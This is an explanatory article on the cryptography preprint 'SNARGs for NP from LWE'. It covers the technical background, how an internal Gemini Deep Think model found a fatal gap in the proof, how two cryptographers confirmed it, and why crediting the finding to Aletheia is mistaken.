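# The error Google's AI found in the preprint "SNARGs for NP from LWE", and its attribution to Aletheia

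## SNARGs and what the preprint claimed to prove

In December 2025, Ziyi Guan of EPFL and Eylon Yogev of Bar-Ilan University posted a cryptography preprint, "SNARGs for NP from LWE", which claimed to construct a kind of very short proof that researchers had sought for decades. An AI model that Google used internally reviewed the preprint and found a fatal gap in its main proof. Two outside cryptographers confirmed the gap, and then Guan and Yogev confirmed it too and withdrew the claim. Google made the episode public in February 2026.

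A SNARG, or succinct non-interactive argument, is a single short message that convinces a verifier that a computational statement is true. NP is the very large class of problems whose solutions anyone can check quickly. LWE, or learning with errors, is the assumption that certain noisy systems of linear equations are hard to solve, even for a quantum computer. The title "SNARGs for NP from LWE" therefore claims short proofs for every statement in NP, with security based on one assumption that cryptographers already trust.

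### A phone, a server and a short proof

*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad et al., 2026), Google's account of the case, illustrates SNARGs with a smartphone that hands a heavy computation to a cloud server. Suppose the phone's owner wants to know whether a university can draw up a timetable that satisfies a million constraints. The server (the prover) searches and reports that such a timetable exists. The phone (the verifier) has no reason to trust the server, whose operator may have cut the search short. The server could send the whole timetable for the phone to check against every constraint, but that is a large download and a lot of work for a phone. With a SNARG, the server instead sends a short string, which the phone quickly tests and then accepts or rejects.

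Completeness is the requirement that an honest server with a real timetable always passes the test. Soundness deals with the dishonest server: if no timetable exists, no efficient cheating prover can get the phone to accept, except with negligible probability. Wu (2021) puts this in symbols. For every false statement $x$ and every efficient cheating prover $P^*$,

$$\Pr[\text{the verifier accepts } x \text{ after talking to } P^*] = \text{negl}(\lambda),$$

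where $\lambda$ is the security parameter (roughly, the key length) and $\text{negl}(\lambda)$ is a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in $\lambda$. Succinctness limits the cost. If $|C|$ is the size of the circuit that checks a solution directly, the prover's message may grow only polynomially in $\lambda + \log|C|$, and the verifier's running time only polynomially in $\lambda + |x| + \log|C|$. Doubling the amount of checking adds one to the logarithm.

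The word "argument" means that soundness holds only against efficient provers, whereas a proof in the strict sense is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Strings that would make the phone accept a nonexistent timetable may well exist, but the argument is secure as long as nobody can find one in a reasonable time. Most of the difficulty Guan and Yogev set out to overcome comes from this difference between proofs and arguments.

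"Non-interactive" means that the server sends one message and the phone sends none. For hard problems, this requires a trusted party to publish a common reference string in advance. Both sides use the string, which does not depend on the statement being proved. Soundness is adaptive if it holds even when a cheating prover chooses the false statement after reading the string. Non-adaptive soundness is weaker because it only covers false statements chosen before the prover sees the string.

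Blockchains already use close relatives of SNARGs, called SNARKs, to verify thousands of transactions with one small proof. SNARKs add a guarantee that the prover knows a solution. In 2025, researchers still lacked a satisfying explanation of why such systems are secure.

### NP, LWE and assumptions that one can test

The timetable question is a typical NP problem. It has a statement $x$ (the constraints), a possible witness $w$ (a timetable), and a fast procedure for checking that $w$ fits $x$. Cryptographers often work with one NP problem, 3SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Every NP problem translates into 3SAT, so a SNARG for 3SAT yields one for all of NP. The smaller class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. For a problem in P, the phone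 could in principle redo the server's work, slowly, but for a problem in NP, the server may hold a witness that the phone could never have found.

An LWE instance starts from a secret vector $s$ of $n$ integers modulo some number $q$. Each sample consists of a random vector $a$ and the number $\langle a, s\rangle + e \bmod q$, where $e$ is a small random error. For example, if $q = 17$ and $s = (3, 5)$, the vector $a = (4, 7)$ gives $12 + 35 = 47$, which is 13 modulo 17, and an error of 1 changes this to 14. School algebra would recover $s$ from a handful of samples if there were no errors, but each step combines equations and so amplifies the errors, and nobody knows an efficient way to recover $s$ when $n$ is large. The formal assumption is that no efficient attacker can even tell LWE samples from uniformly random numbers.

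The preprint needed a stronger assumption than ordinary LWE, namely that LWE is sub-exponentially hard. Guan and Yogev define this in *SNARGs for NP via Fiat–Shamir in the Plain Model*, a revised version of the preprint from early 2026: for every $c > 1$ there is a $c'$ such that no attacker of size $2^{\lambda^{1/c}}$ can distinguish the samples from random with probability more than $2^{-\lambda^{1/c'}}$. The assumption is stronger because such attackers are far more powerful than polynomial-time ones. Other work on SNARGs had already assumed it.

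A year later, the unstructured form of LWE that Guan and Yogev define still looks sound. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a quantum algorithm that attacks some structured variants, versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, in quasi-polynomial time. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic found no improved attack on systems that use unstructured lattices, and other results in the same collection strengthen the case for them.

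LWE is also falsifiable. *Separating Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments From All Falsifiable Assumptions* (Gentry and Wichs, 2010) calls an assumption falsifiable if it can be written as a game between an attacker and an efficient challenger that can decide whether the attacker won. In the LWE game, the challenger sends either LWE samples or random numbers, and the attacker guesses which. Anyone with a working attack can prove it by winning repeatedly.

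The "knowledge of exponent" assumption is the standard example of a non-falsifiable assumption. It holds that anyone who produces a pair of group elements in a certain relation must know a secret exponent behind them. Refuting it would require showing that some program produces such pairs although no efficient procedure could extract the exponent from it, and no challenger can check that by playing a game. People who attack LWE, by contrast, can tell when they have succeeded, so years without a successful attack on LWE are stronger evidence than years without a refutation of a knowledge assumption.

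### What cryptographers already had

SNARGs for NP existed before December 2025. Woodruff and colleagues list three ways of getting them and find fault with each.

The most efficient constructions have security proofs in the random oracle model, in which everyone, including attackers, can query a perfectly random function. No real program is a perfectly random function, so practitioners substitute a concrete hash function and choose its parameters from the idealized analysis, as *Untangling the Security of Kilian's Protocol* (Chiesa, Dall'Agnol, Guan, Yogev and colleagues, 2024) describes. Systems built this way have held up well in use, but their security is heuristic because the proofs assume a random function that the deployed systems do not contain.

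Other constructions avoid the random oracle but rely on non-falsifiable assumptions, such as knowledge of exponent. These assumptions are hard to test, and some imply conclusions that Woodruff and colleagues consider too strong to be true.

Another approach uses indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), a powerful tool that scrambles programs so that if two programs have the same length and behaviour, nobody can tell their scrambled versions apart. In 2014, Amit Sahai and Brent Waters used iO and one-way functions to build a SNARG for NP with non-adaptive soundness, and later papers achieved adaptive soundness by the same means. The objection to this approach is that known constructions of iO are extremely complicated and slow, and rely on a lot of advanced mathematics.

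A SNARG for NP with a proof outside idealized models already existed, so the value of one from LWE would have been in the assumption it used. Woodruff and colleagues call a SNARG from LWE the "holy grail" of the area, since much of post-quantum cryptography already relies on the same assumption.

Gentry and Wichs had also proved that no black-box reduction can establish the security of any SNARG for NP from any falsifiable assumption, including LWE. A black-box reduction is a security proof that turns any successful attacker into an attack on the assumption by running the attacker without looking at its code. Almost all proofs in cryptography have this form. Guan and Yogev treat the result as an obstacle to adaptively sound SNARGs, and the theorem in their revised version covers only non-adaptive soundness. The result therefore made a SNARG from LWE seem less likely but did not rule one out.

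Meanwhile, researchers had been building SNARGs from LWE for some kinds of computation. *SNARGs for Bounded Depth Computations and PPAD Hardness from Sub-Exponential LWE*, by Jawale, Kalai and colleagues, handled computations of limited depth. For a circuit of size $S$ and depth $D$, the proof has length $D \cdot \text{polylog}(S)$, which is short only if the computation is shallow, meaning that most of it can run in parallel. *SNARGs for P from LWE*, by Choudhuri, Jain and Jin (2021), removed the dependence on depth and covered every deterministic polynomial-time computation. Its proof about $T$ steps has length polylogarithmic in $T$ and requires only ordinary LWE. The same paper gives batch arguments for NP, which prove $k$ statements at once with a message that grows only with the size of a single witness. This makes the proof much shorter when $k$ is large, but doesn't help with one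 statement that has one long witness, as in the phone's case.

Jin, Kalai and colleagues (2024) came closest to NP itself. *SNARGs under LWE via Propositional Proofs* constructs SNARGs from LWE for every NP language that has propositional proofs of non-membership. In the timetable example, this means that whenever no timetable exists, there is a derivation in formal logic showing that none can. The derivation has to exist, but the prover and the verifier need not know it. The SNARG's size grows polylogarithmically with the length of the derivation, and the reference string grows with the memory needed to verify it. Some languages of interest to cryptographers qualify, including one based on the Diffie–Hellman problem. Nobody expects such short derivations for all of NP, because they would imply that NP equals its complement class coNP. Zhengzhong Jin, a co-author of both the 2021 and the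 2024 papers, later became one of the two outside experts who checked the AI model's finding.

Guan and Yogev claimed to have taken the step from these special cases to all of NP. Other teams have since proposed routes that assume new conjectures. *SNARGs for NP and Non-Signaling PCPs, Revisited* (Devadas, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) is one example.

### The Kilian–Micali design

Guan and Yogev took the overall structure of their construction from the oldest SNARG design. Joe Kilian introduced it as an interactive protocol in 1992, and Silvio Micali then made it non-interactive.

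Its first ingredient is a probabilistically checkable proof (PCP), a long proof that a verifier can check by reading a few randomly chosen places. For a 3SAT formula of size $n$, there are PCPs of length $n$ bits, up to logarithmic factors. The verifier reads a constant number of bits, always accepts a correct proof of a true statement, and rejects any supposed proof of a false one with probability at least one half. Repeating the check forty times independently brings the chance of accepting a false statement below one in a trillion.

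A PCP alone does not help the phone. It is longer than the timetable, so the phone gains nothing by downloading it, and if the phone requests particular bits over the network, a dishonest server can make up each answer to suit the question. The server has to fix the whole string before it learns which bits the phone will read. It can do this with a vector commitment, a short digest that fixes a long string and lets its maker later reveal chosen entries with evidence that they belong to the string.

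The usual vector commitment is a Merkle tree. The server hashes each entry of the string, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single root remains, which serves as the digest. To reveal one entry, the server sends it with the neighbouring hash at each level, and the phone recomputes the path to the root. For a string of about a million entries, the server sends 20 hashes per revealed entry.

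Kilian's protocol puts the two together. The server commits to a PCP, the phone replies with random questions, and the server opens the answers. Micali removed the phone's message by means of the Fiat–Shamir transformation, which computes the verifier's random questions with a hash function. The complete procedure for a statement $x$ runs like this:

1. The server writes a PCP $\Pi$ for $x$, using its witness.
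2. It computes a commitment $cm$ to $\Pi$.
3. It computes $\rho = h(x, cm)$, where $h$ is the Fiat–Shamir hash function, and uses $\rho$ as the random coins that pick the places to read.
4. It sends $cm$, the entries of $\Pi$ at those places, and the evidence that opens them.

The phone recomputes $\rho$, checks the openings against $cm$, and runs the PCP verifier on the entries. Since $\rho$ depends on $cm$, the server cannot choose the questions first and then tailor a proof to them, at least if $h$ behaves like a random function.

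The interactive version rests on firm ground. Chiesa and colleagues bound the probability that a cheating prover succeeds against it by

$$\epsilon_{\text{ARG}} \le \epsilon_{\text{PCP}} + \epsilon_{\text{VC}} + \epsilon.$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{PCP}}$ is the chance of fooling the PCP verifier, $\epsilon_{\text{VC}}$ is the chance of breaking the commitment by opening one place in two different ways, and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance the analyst may choose. A smaller tolerance makes the attack on the commitment slower. The attack takes about $\ell/\epsilon$ times as long as the cheating prover, where $\ell$ is the length of the PCP, because it uses a technique called rewinding. The analyst runs the cheating prover up to its commitment, asks one set of questions, returns it to the same point, asks another set, and repeats until the answers make up nearly the whole PCP. Either the verifier would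 usually reject this reconstructed PCP, or two of the answers contradict each other and the commitment is broken.

### Why Fiat–Shamir is hard to justify here

Rewinding stops working once the hash function chooses the questions, because a fixed $h$ gives each commitment exactly one set of questions. In the random oracle model, the analyst doesn't need to rewind, because they can read the PCP from the values the prover sends to the oracle. They can't do this with a concrete hash function, because the prover computes the hashes privately.

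Researchers have found another way for interactive proofs, which, unlike arguments, are sound even against an all-powerful prover. For a false statement and any given first message, only a tiny fraction of the possible questions are "bad", meaning that they let a cheating prover succeed. The first message completely determines which questions are bad, so one can look for a hash function $h$ for which no efficient attacker can find a message $m$ such that $h(m)$ is one of $m$'s own bad questions. Such functions are called correlation-intractable, and researchers have built them from LWE for several kinds of sparse relation, in which bad questions are rare. Jawale and colleagues obtained their SNARG by applying Fiat–Shamir to interactive proofs in this way.

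The approach fails for Kilian's protocol because of the commitment. There are far more million-bit strings than 256-bit digests, so enormous numbers of strings must share a digest. The commitment is only computationally binding, meaning that the other strings exist but the server cannot find them. For a given $cm$ and nearly any questions $\rho$, we should expect some string with digest $cm$ to contain entries that would satisfy the verifier at the queried places. Almost every question therefore formally counts as bad, so the relation is no longer sparse and correlation intractability gives no protection.

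There is evidence that this is more than a weakness of one proof technique. In *On the (In)security of Kilian-Based SNARGs*, Bartusek, Bronfman and colleagues (2019) constructed a collision-resistant hash function for the commitment that makes the Kilian–Micali design unsound for a very large class of PCPs, whichever Fiat–Shamir hash is used. Their function is contrived, and its collision resistance depends on very strong assumptions, so it does not threaten systems in use. But it means that no security proof can treat the commitment as an arbitrary collision-resistant component. Bartusek and colleagues conclude that a proof must exploit special structure in both the commitment's hash function and the PCP.

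### The claim

Woodruff and colleagues report that Guan and Yogev's original preprint claimed a SNARG for all of NP, assuming only sub-exponential LWE, and introduced two new components, PCP shadows and a lattice-based scheme called a function vector commitment. The revised version from early 2026 keeps both and explains how they fit together.

A PCP shadow is a short digest of a PCP from which the verifier's decision can be predicted. A randomized algorithm $F$ takes the PCP string $\Pi$ and random bits $\gamma$ and outputs a shadow $z$. A second algorithm, the decider $D$, takes $z$ and the verifier's coins $\rho$ and outputs accept or reject. For a false statement, Guan and Yogev require $D$ to agree with the PCP verifier for most choices of $\gamma$ (correctness). They also require that, for any possible shadow, $D$ accepts only a small fraction of all $\rho$ (sparsity). A further condition,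 consistency, ties the shadow to the entries that the verifier reads, and the fatal gap was in this condition.

The function vector commitment then makes the shadow binding. Guan and Yogev adapted an idea from earlier SNARGs for parts of NP, which use hash functions with short outputs. These bind statistically, meaning even against attackers with unlimited computing power, at one position of the string, and that position is hidden from the prover. Guan and Yogev replace the hidden position with a hidden function $f$. Their commitment is far too short to determine the string $\Pi$, but it does determine $f(\Pi)$, provided that value is short, and whoever holds a secret trapdoor can extract it. If $f$ is the algorithm that computes the shadow, every commitment determines exactly one shadow. The reference string contains the random bits $\gamma$ in encrypted form, so that a cheating prover cannot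 craft a PCP whose shadow misleads the decider.

With both parts in place, the bad questions are rare again. Suppose a server gets a false statement accepted. Then the PCP verifier has accepted on coins $\rho = h(cm)$, and the commitment $cm$ hides a shadow $z$. If $D$ rejects on $z$ and $\rho$, the prediction of the verifier's decision from $z$ was wrong. This happens for only a few values of $\gamma$, and the server would have had to hit one of them without seeing $\gamma$. If $D$ accepts, $\rho$ belongs to the small set of coins that $z$ allows. Since $cm$ determines $z$, it also determines that set, and $h$, a correlation-intractable hash function built from LWE, keeps $h(cm)$ out of it. In both cases, the server can cheat successfully only with small probability.

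The plan is attractive and directly answers the demand of Bartusek and colleagues, since the PCP and the commitment both have special structure and are designed for each other. zkSecurity, a security firm that sells an AI auditing tool, recalls in its blog post *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers* that the result was announced on X and that the community celebrated it.

At that point the claim had only preprint status. The Cryptology ePrint Archive received the paper on December 26, 2025, and still lists its publication status as "Preprint". The record now carries the title of the latest revision, Guan and Yogev (2025), *Micali’s SNARG, Function Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir*. By the archive's own description, which has changed little since about 2000, an editor approves each new submission but checks its content only to confirm that it deals with cryptology, and nobody referees it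 for quality or correctness. Authors can replace their text at any time, and they can remove a paper, for instance after finding a mistake, though the archive keeps the title and abstract.

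## What was published, when, and which AI system found the error

According to Nicolas Mohnblatt's account for zkSecurity, Guan announced the result on X and reported there a few days later that the paper had a bug which she and Yogev did not know how to fix. They eventually withdrew the claim, and Mohnblatt thought the story had ended there. He learned only later, when he came across the paper by Woodruff and colleagues and saw Guan and Yogev among its authors, that Gemini, Google's AI model, had found the bug.

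### A month between the bug and the news of its finder

The Cryptology ePrint Archive received Guan and Yogev's preprint on 26 December 2025. Mohnblatt gives no dates for the posts on X, but if Guan announced the result soon after submitting it, her post about the bug dates from around the turn of the year. On that timing, cryptographers could have known for about a month that the proof had failed before Woodruff and colleagues' paper, which appeared on 3 February 2026, reported that an AI model had found the error.

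The short interval also means people checked the finding quickly. Woodruff and colleagues give no dates, but they say Google's side told Guan and Yogev of the gap only after the two outside cryptographers had confirmed it. If the bug Guan reported is the one the model found, as Mohnblatt takes it to be, all of this happened between the submission and Guan's second post.

There is good reason to think the two bugs are the same. Guan and Yogev wrote the relevant section of Google's paper with David Woodruff, a computer scientist at Google Research and Carnegie Mellon University, although the section refers to Guan and Yogev in the third person as "the paper's authors". Researchers rarely put their names to a detailed account of how a machine refuted their own theorem, so the basic story is hard to doubt. But it is a joint account by the people involved, published by the company whose model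 is credited, and zkSecurity's post relies on it for everything about the model's role.

Aletheia, the system the press later credited, became publicly known at almost the same time. On 31 January, Asher (2026), in *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem*, told a forum for users of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that Google DeepMind appeared to have a new agent called Aletheia. It had solved an open problem posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Woodruff and colleagues' paper came out on 3 February. On 10 February, zkSecurity published Mohnblatt's post, and Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) described Aletheia in full in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*. On 11 February, Luong and Mirrokni (2026), in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, presented both of Google's papers in one post on Google DeepMind's website.

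### The model in Google's account

In their section on the SNARG preprint, Woodruff and colleagues say only that they used "a Google-internal LLM" (large language model), without giving its name or version. Near the start of their paper, they state that the model in each case study is an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think that Google used internally, unless the case study specifies otherwise.

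Gemini Deep Think is a mode of Google's Gemini model that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers. In July 2025 an advanced version solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. Woodruff and colleagues trained their version further with reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, and gave it access to a curated collection of good solutions to mathematical problems. They also added a long chain of verification calls at the end, so the system checked its output many times before human experts looked at it.

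The phrase "a Google-internal LLM" is vague, but two statements in Luong and Mirrokni's post suggest that it probably isn't an exception to the general note. First, they credit an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think with the work on the 18 research problems in Woodruff and colleagues' paper, and they cite the section on the SNARG error by number as one of the outcomes. Second, they write that an advanced Gemini Deep Think helped review papers for the 2026 edition of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Woodruff and colleagues say that Google had used the approach from the SNARG review to give STOC authors preliminary feedback.

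An advanced internal version of Gemini Deep Think therefore most likely found the error. Nobody has said publicly which version, so it is somewhat unclear what the finding implies for other Gemini models. Woodruff and colleagues write in their introduction that readers can apply the paper's common recipes to publicly available Gemini models. That may be true, but zkSecurity points out that the model behind this result is not publicly available, so outsiders cannot repeat the review under the same conditions.

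### What Aletheia is

Aletheia is an agent, and Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, offers a handy first definition of that word: an agent is a model plus a harness. The harness is the software around the model, which decides when to call it, what to show it and what to do with its answers. In Aletheia's case, the model is again an advanced Gemini Deep Think. Feng and colleagues divide the work among three subagents, each of which makes its own calls to the underlying model:

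1. The Generator receives a problem and writes a candidate solution in ordinary mathematical prose.
2. The Verifier examines the candidate. If it judges the solution correct, Aletheia outputs it. If it finds a critical flaw, the Generator starts again.
3. If the Verifier finds only minor faults, the Reviser repairs them and sends the new version back to the Verifier.

The loop ends when the Verifier accepts a solution or Aletheia reaches a preset number of attempts. In the second case, Aletheia reports failure, which Feng and colleagues value because it saves their human collaborators from reading bad proofs.

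Feng and colleagues made the Verifier separate because they noticed that a model that misses a flaw while working out a solution can often recognise it later, when given the finished answer without the reasoning that led there. They suggest two possible reasons. Training may reward a model for guessing or bluffing, or the long reasoning may lend misleading support to its conclusion, making a wrong answer look more probable than it should. They do not decide between these explanations, and the design doesn't depend on which is right.

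Aletheia also uses Google Search and browses the web. Without such tools, the model often cited papers that did not exist. Internet access alone did not fix this, but extensive training in using the tools greatly reduced the number of invented titles and authors. Subtler mistakes remained, such as citing a real paper for a theorem it does not contain. Feng and colleagues also gave the agent Python, which made little difference to its calculation errors.

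The results that Feng and colleagues report for Aletheia all come from attempts to solve problems. The agent produced all the mathematical content of a paper on "eigenweights", certain constants in arithmetic geometry. It supplied the strategy for a proof about systems of interacting particles, and Lee and Seo, the human authors, worked out the details. It also answered four open questions from a database of Erdős problems and improved individual steps in two further papers. Feng and colleagues sort all of these results into a table by novelty and degree of autonomy. Their main text, including the table, does not include the SNARG error or any other case from cryptography, even in a later revision.

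### Why the finding does not belong to Aletheia

The two papers refer to each other only as related work. Woodruff and colleagues describe the research by Feng's group as "concurrent and independent", with similar Gemini-based models and techniques but a focus on pure mathematics. In their survey of related work, Feng and colleagues describe Woodruff's paper in one sentence as a collection of case studies in fields close to mathematics.

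The dates alone do not rule out Aletheia, which Feng and colleagues ran on 700 Erdős problems between 2 and 9 December 2025, more than two weeks before the preprint reached the archive. Woodruff and colleagues also had no need to keep Aletheia's name secret, because Asher's forum thread had already made it public. If Aletheia had reviewed the preprint, both groups would have had a good reason to say so, especially Feng's group, which argues at length for precise reporting of what AI systems contribute to mathematics.

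That group treats Aletheia and Gemini Deep Think as different systems. Feng and colleagues propose a "Human-AI Interaction Card", a short table that lists who or what did each step of a project. On the card for the particle paper, Gemini 3 Deep Think answers the opening question and Aletheia answers the harder one that follows. Woodruff and colleagues print no such card for the SNARG case, though one would have shown which system found the error.

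The systems are still similar in that both work in ordinary mathematical language instead of formal proof code, and both repeatedly check a first answer. In the SNARG review, the prompt instructed the model to criticise and rewrite its own review, whereas Aletheia's harness assigns writing, checking and revising to separate subagents. The tasks also differ, because Aletheia's Verifier judges solutions that Aletheia has just written, while the reviewing model had to find an error in a long paper by other people.

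To test how much the harness matters, Feng and colleagues gave the problems that Aletheia had solved to Gemini Deep Think, which uses the same base model. Deep Think solved 8 of the 13 Erdős problems for which Aletheia had found correct and relevant answers, using about twice as much computing power per problem. It also reproduced the AI's contribution to three of five research papers, but failed on the eigenweights problem and on the more important of the two questions in the particle paper. The comparison favours Aletheia because it included only problems that Aletheia had already solved, and nobody ran the reverse test on problems that only Deep Think had solved. Even so, the gap is large enough that one system's record is a poor predictor of the other's.

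The attribution matters in practice because a reader who credits Aletheia with the SNARG finding will probably use its success rate on the Erdős problems to judge how far to trust the finding. That rate measures how often a different system solved open problems, so it is little help in estimating how often the reviewing model is right when it reports an error in a paper. Crediting Aletheia also misleads readers about how much the AI did by itself. Feng and colleagues present Aletheia as a step towards autonomous research, but in the SNARG case people chose the preprint, wrote an elaborate prompt and had experts check the answer.

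### How Aletheia came to get the credit

Luong and Mirrokni's post makes the confusion easy to understand. They introduce Aletheia early, in a part about pure mathematics, with a diagram of its loop. Woodruff and colleagues' work comes later, in a part about physics and computer science, with a different diagram that does not mention Aletheia. But they say the work in this part "builds on similar agentic reasoning ideas", and Aletheia is the only agent they name. The SNARG error is not among their five highlights, and the half-sentence that alludes to it gives a section number without describing the case. The post also appeared under the name of Google DeepMind, which made Aletheia, although the paper with the SNARG case lists its Google authors under Google Research.

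The attribution to Aletheia appears in The Decoder's news report on the two papers, *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*. Its opening sentence credits Aletheia with writing a mathematics paper independently, disproving a decade-old conjecture, and catching an error that cryptography experts had missed. Only the mathematics paper is Aletheia's. The conjecture, from a 2015 paper on online algorithms, is another case study from Woodruff and colleagues, and their general note about Gemini Deep Think also covers it. The article is more accurate further down, where it discusses the SNARG case under Google's "second paper" and says that "the model" found the error.

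The Decoder also writes that human reviewers had missed the discrepancy "during initial peer review". Woodruff and colleagues had written that it "had escaped initial human review", without explaining whose review they meant. Peer review means that a journal or conference has asked independent specialists to examine a paper before accepting it, and there is no public sign that this had happened. The work was an unrefereed preprint, and The Decoder calls it a preprint in the sentence before the one that mentions peer review.

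Whether a paper has been peer reviewed affects how impressive the finding looks. A fatal error that a model catches after peer review is one that specialists missed even though their job was to look for it, usually with weeks or months to do so. As far as anyone has reported, the only people who had missed this gap were the two authors and whoever read the preprint in its first days online, at the end of December. Some of those readers were surely experts, but few can have worked through the whole proof before Guan announced the bug, and nobody knows how long they would have taken to find it without the model.

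## How the model reviewed the preprint and how people checked its finding

Woodruff and colleagues gave the preprint to the model, with an elaborate prompt, as part of an experiment to see what AI models can do for research in theoretical computer science. The model's final review reported a fatal flaw in the part of the construction dealing with PCP shadows: the definition required consistency for every choice of the shadow's randomness, but the construction achieved it only for most choices. Nearly everything the public knows about the review comes from their account, which fills about three pages of a 150-page paper.

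### A prompt in five steps

Woodruff and colleagues deliberately did more than ask the model to "check the proof". They write that standard prompts often lead to superficial reviews or hallucinations when the mathematics is complex. A superficial review can let a false theorem through because each step of the proof looks plausible. A hallucination in a review is typically an objection that relies on a theorem nobody has proved, or an error that isn't there, which sends an expert looking for it.

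*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026), which Woodruff also co-wrote, compares single calls to a standard Gemini model with a larger reviewing system. The single calls were more likely to accept complex mathematical claims without scrutiny.

The prompt for the SNARG preprint made the model review the paper and then review its own review, twice:

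1. The model writes a first review, which must be strictly objective and may only identify errors and suggest improvements.
2. It criticises that review. It has to verify every derivation, look for hallucinations and make sure that any error it claims is a substantive one.
3. It writes a revised review that includes the corrections.
4. It criticises the revised review in turn, to refine the logic and to make sure that the review covers the whole paper, appendices included.
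5. It writes the final review, to strict mathematical standards.

The first step leaves out much of what a referee usually writes, such as a summary of the paper and an opinion on its importance. It also biases the model towards finding fault, because an instruction to look only for errors implies that there are some, and a model trained to follow instructions will usually produce a few. For research problems, Luong and Mirrokni recommend "balanced prompting", which means asking for a proof or a refutation at the same time so that the model does not simply confirm the assumption in the question.

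In the second step, the model checks the objections in its first review. Suppose the first review contains the objection that a lemma divides by a quantity that could be zero. If an earlier definition rules out zero, the model should drop the objection. Otherwise the objection stays, and the model can state it more exactly in the revised review. In the fourth step, the model repeats this check and also looks for omissions. This is useful for a paper this long (the early 2026 revision has 43 pages) because a model has limited room to reason. Jayaram and colleagues warn that verifying complex claims can easily take more text than a single model call can hold.

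One weakness of the design is that the same model wrote the reviews and criticised them. In zkSecurity's own security audits, the second pass seems to work better when a different agent does it, and better still when a different model does, though the firm adds that nobody knows why, or whether the effect is real. Aletheia's designers separated its Verifier from its Generator for a similar reason.

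It is also unclear how much the self-correction contributed. Woodruff and colleagues call it critical in identifying the flaw, but they do not report trying a plain prompt on the same preprint, and they describe only what the final review flagged. The first review may already have caught the flaw, and the later steps may only have kept it while removing some of the other points. Or the model may have found it only when it went back over the paper. If the first review caught it, a much simpler prompt might work just as well for anyone who wants to copy the method.

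### Two verdicts and a tag for gaps

Woodruff and colleagues combined the five steps with a protocol for mathematical rigour that allowed two verdicts. The model could declare a "Complete Proof" only if it had verified every step, and had to declare "Structured Partial Progress" if it found any gap. It also had to mark each gap or unproven assumption with a specific tag.

This rule keeps the model from concluding only that a proof appears to be correct, as busy human referees often do. If the model can verify only thirty-nine of a proof's forty lemmas, it has to answer "Structured Partial Progress", and the tag shows which lemma is unverified. This strictness helps with errors like the one in the preprint, where the definition and the construction each look reasonable alone and the problem appears only when someone compares them.

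It is less clear what the verdicts applied to. They sound like labels for a solution the model wrote itself, and the last line of the published prompt begins with "For your proof", although the model was reviewing a proof by other people. In another case study, Woodruff and colleagues mention that throughout their paper they added text asking the model to be rigorous in its proofs and to check its answers thoroughly. They probably reused this text for the SNARG review. The labels could refer to Guan and Yogev's proof, for which the right verdict was "Structured Partial Progress". They could also refer to the model's own argument that the proof fails, for which "Complete Proof" would be right if the model had fully established the gap. Woodruff and colleagues do not report which verdict the model gave.

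### What Google has not disclosed

Woodruff and colleagues describe the method well enough for others to imitate it, but not to repeat it. The exact model is not public, and neither is the "rigor text", as zkSecurity points out. Woodruff and colleagues say they do not specify this text, but give no reason.

Even the five steps are probably a paraphrase. Woodruff and colleagues present them as the explicit instructions, but the second step contains the words "The model was told to verify every derivation", which reads as a description of the prompt rather than part of it.

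They do not say how many times they ran the prompt, either. If a single run finds the fatal gap with probability $p$, then $k$ independent runs find it at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a single run succeeds with probability $p = 0.1$, the chance of at least one success is about 65% in ten runs and about 96% in thirty. A success after an unknown number of runs is therefore little help in estimating $p$, which is what someone with one paper and one run would want to know. Extra runs also give people more issues to check. In an example from Jayaram and colleagues, each run has the same 10% chance of success and raises ten potential issues, so after ten runs a person has to sift through about a hundred issues to find one valid, critical error.

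Woodruff and colleagues write of "the model's final review" in the singular, which suggests that they ran the prompt once, or at least passed on only one result. They don't rule out other attempts. They also don't say how they chose this preprint, or how many other papers they reviewed in the same experiment without finding anything worth reporting.

The review itself is also unpublished, although Google has been more open about comparable work. Elsewhere in the same paper, Euiwoong Lee of the University of Michigan includes two long answers that the model gave to his question about the Max-Cut problem, and explains what he could not follow in the first one. Luong and Mirrokni link to the prompts and outputs behind the Aletheia results. For the SNARG preprint, only a paraphrase of one point from the review is available. Outsiders can't tell how clearly the model stated the gap, where it appeared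 among the criticisms, or how much of the explanation Woodruff, Guan and Yogev added when they wrote up the case.

### Two cryptographers check the critique

Woodruff and colleagues advise researchers to treat the model as a bright junior collaborator whose mathematics someone still has to check. In this case, they sent the model's detailed critique to two cryptographers, Aayush Jain of Carnegie Mellon University and Zhengzhong Jin of Northeastern University, who reviewed it along with the preprint.

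Few people work closer to the subject than Jin. Besides his SNARGs from LWE for P and for parts of NP, he co-wrote *Unambiguous SNARGs for P from LWE with Applications to PPAD Hardness* (2025) with Chen, Freitag and colleagues. He has also studied the limits of such constructions in *On the Impossibility of SNARGs with Short CRS* (2026), where he and Chen revisit the Gentry–Wichs barrier for non-adaptive soundness. They had already presented that work at a conference in 2025. According to his Northeastern University staff profile, *Zhengzhong Jin*, he has worked on a proof system that lets clients delegate heavy computation to an untrusted server, as in the example of the phone and its timetable.

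Jain is known for his work on indistinguishability obfuscation. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020), Jain, Lin and Sahai showed how to construct it from the sub-exponential hardness of four assumptions, including LWE. According to UCLA, where Jain earned his doctorate, this solved a problem that had been open for two decades. He has since studied a variant called sparse LWE and worked on obfuscation from lattices, so the two experts between them knew both SNARGs and LWE.

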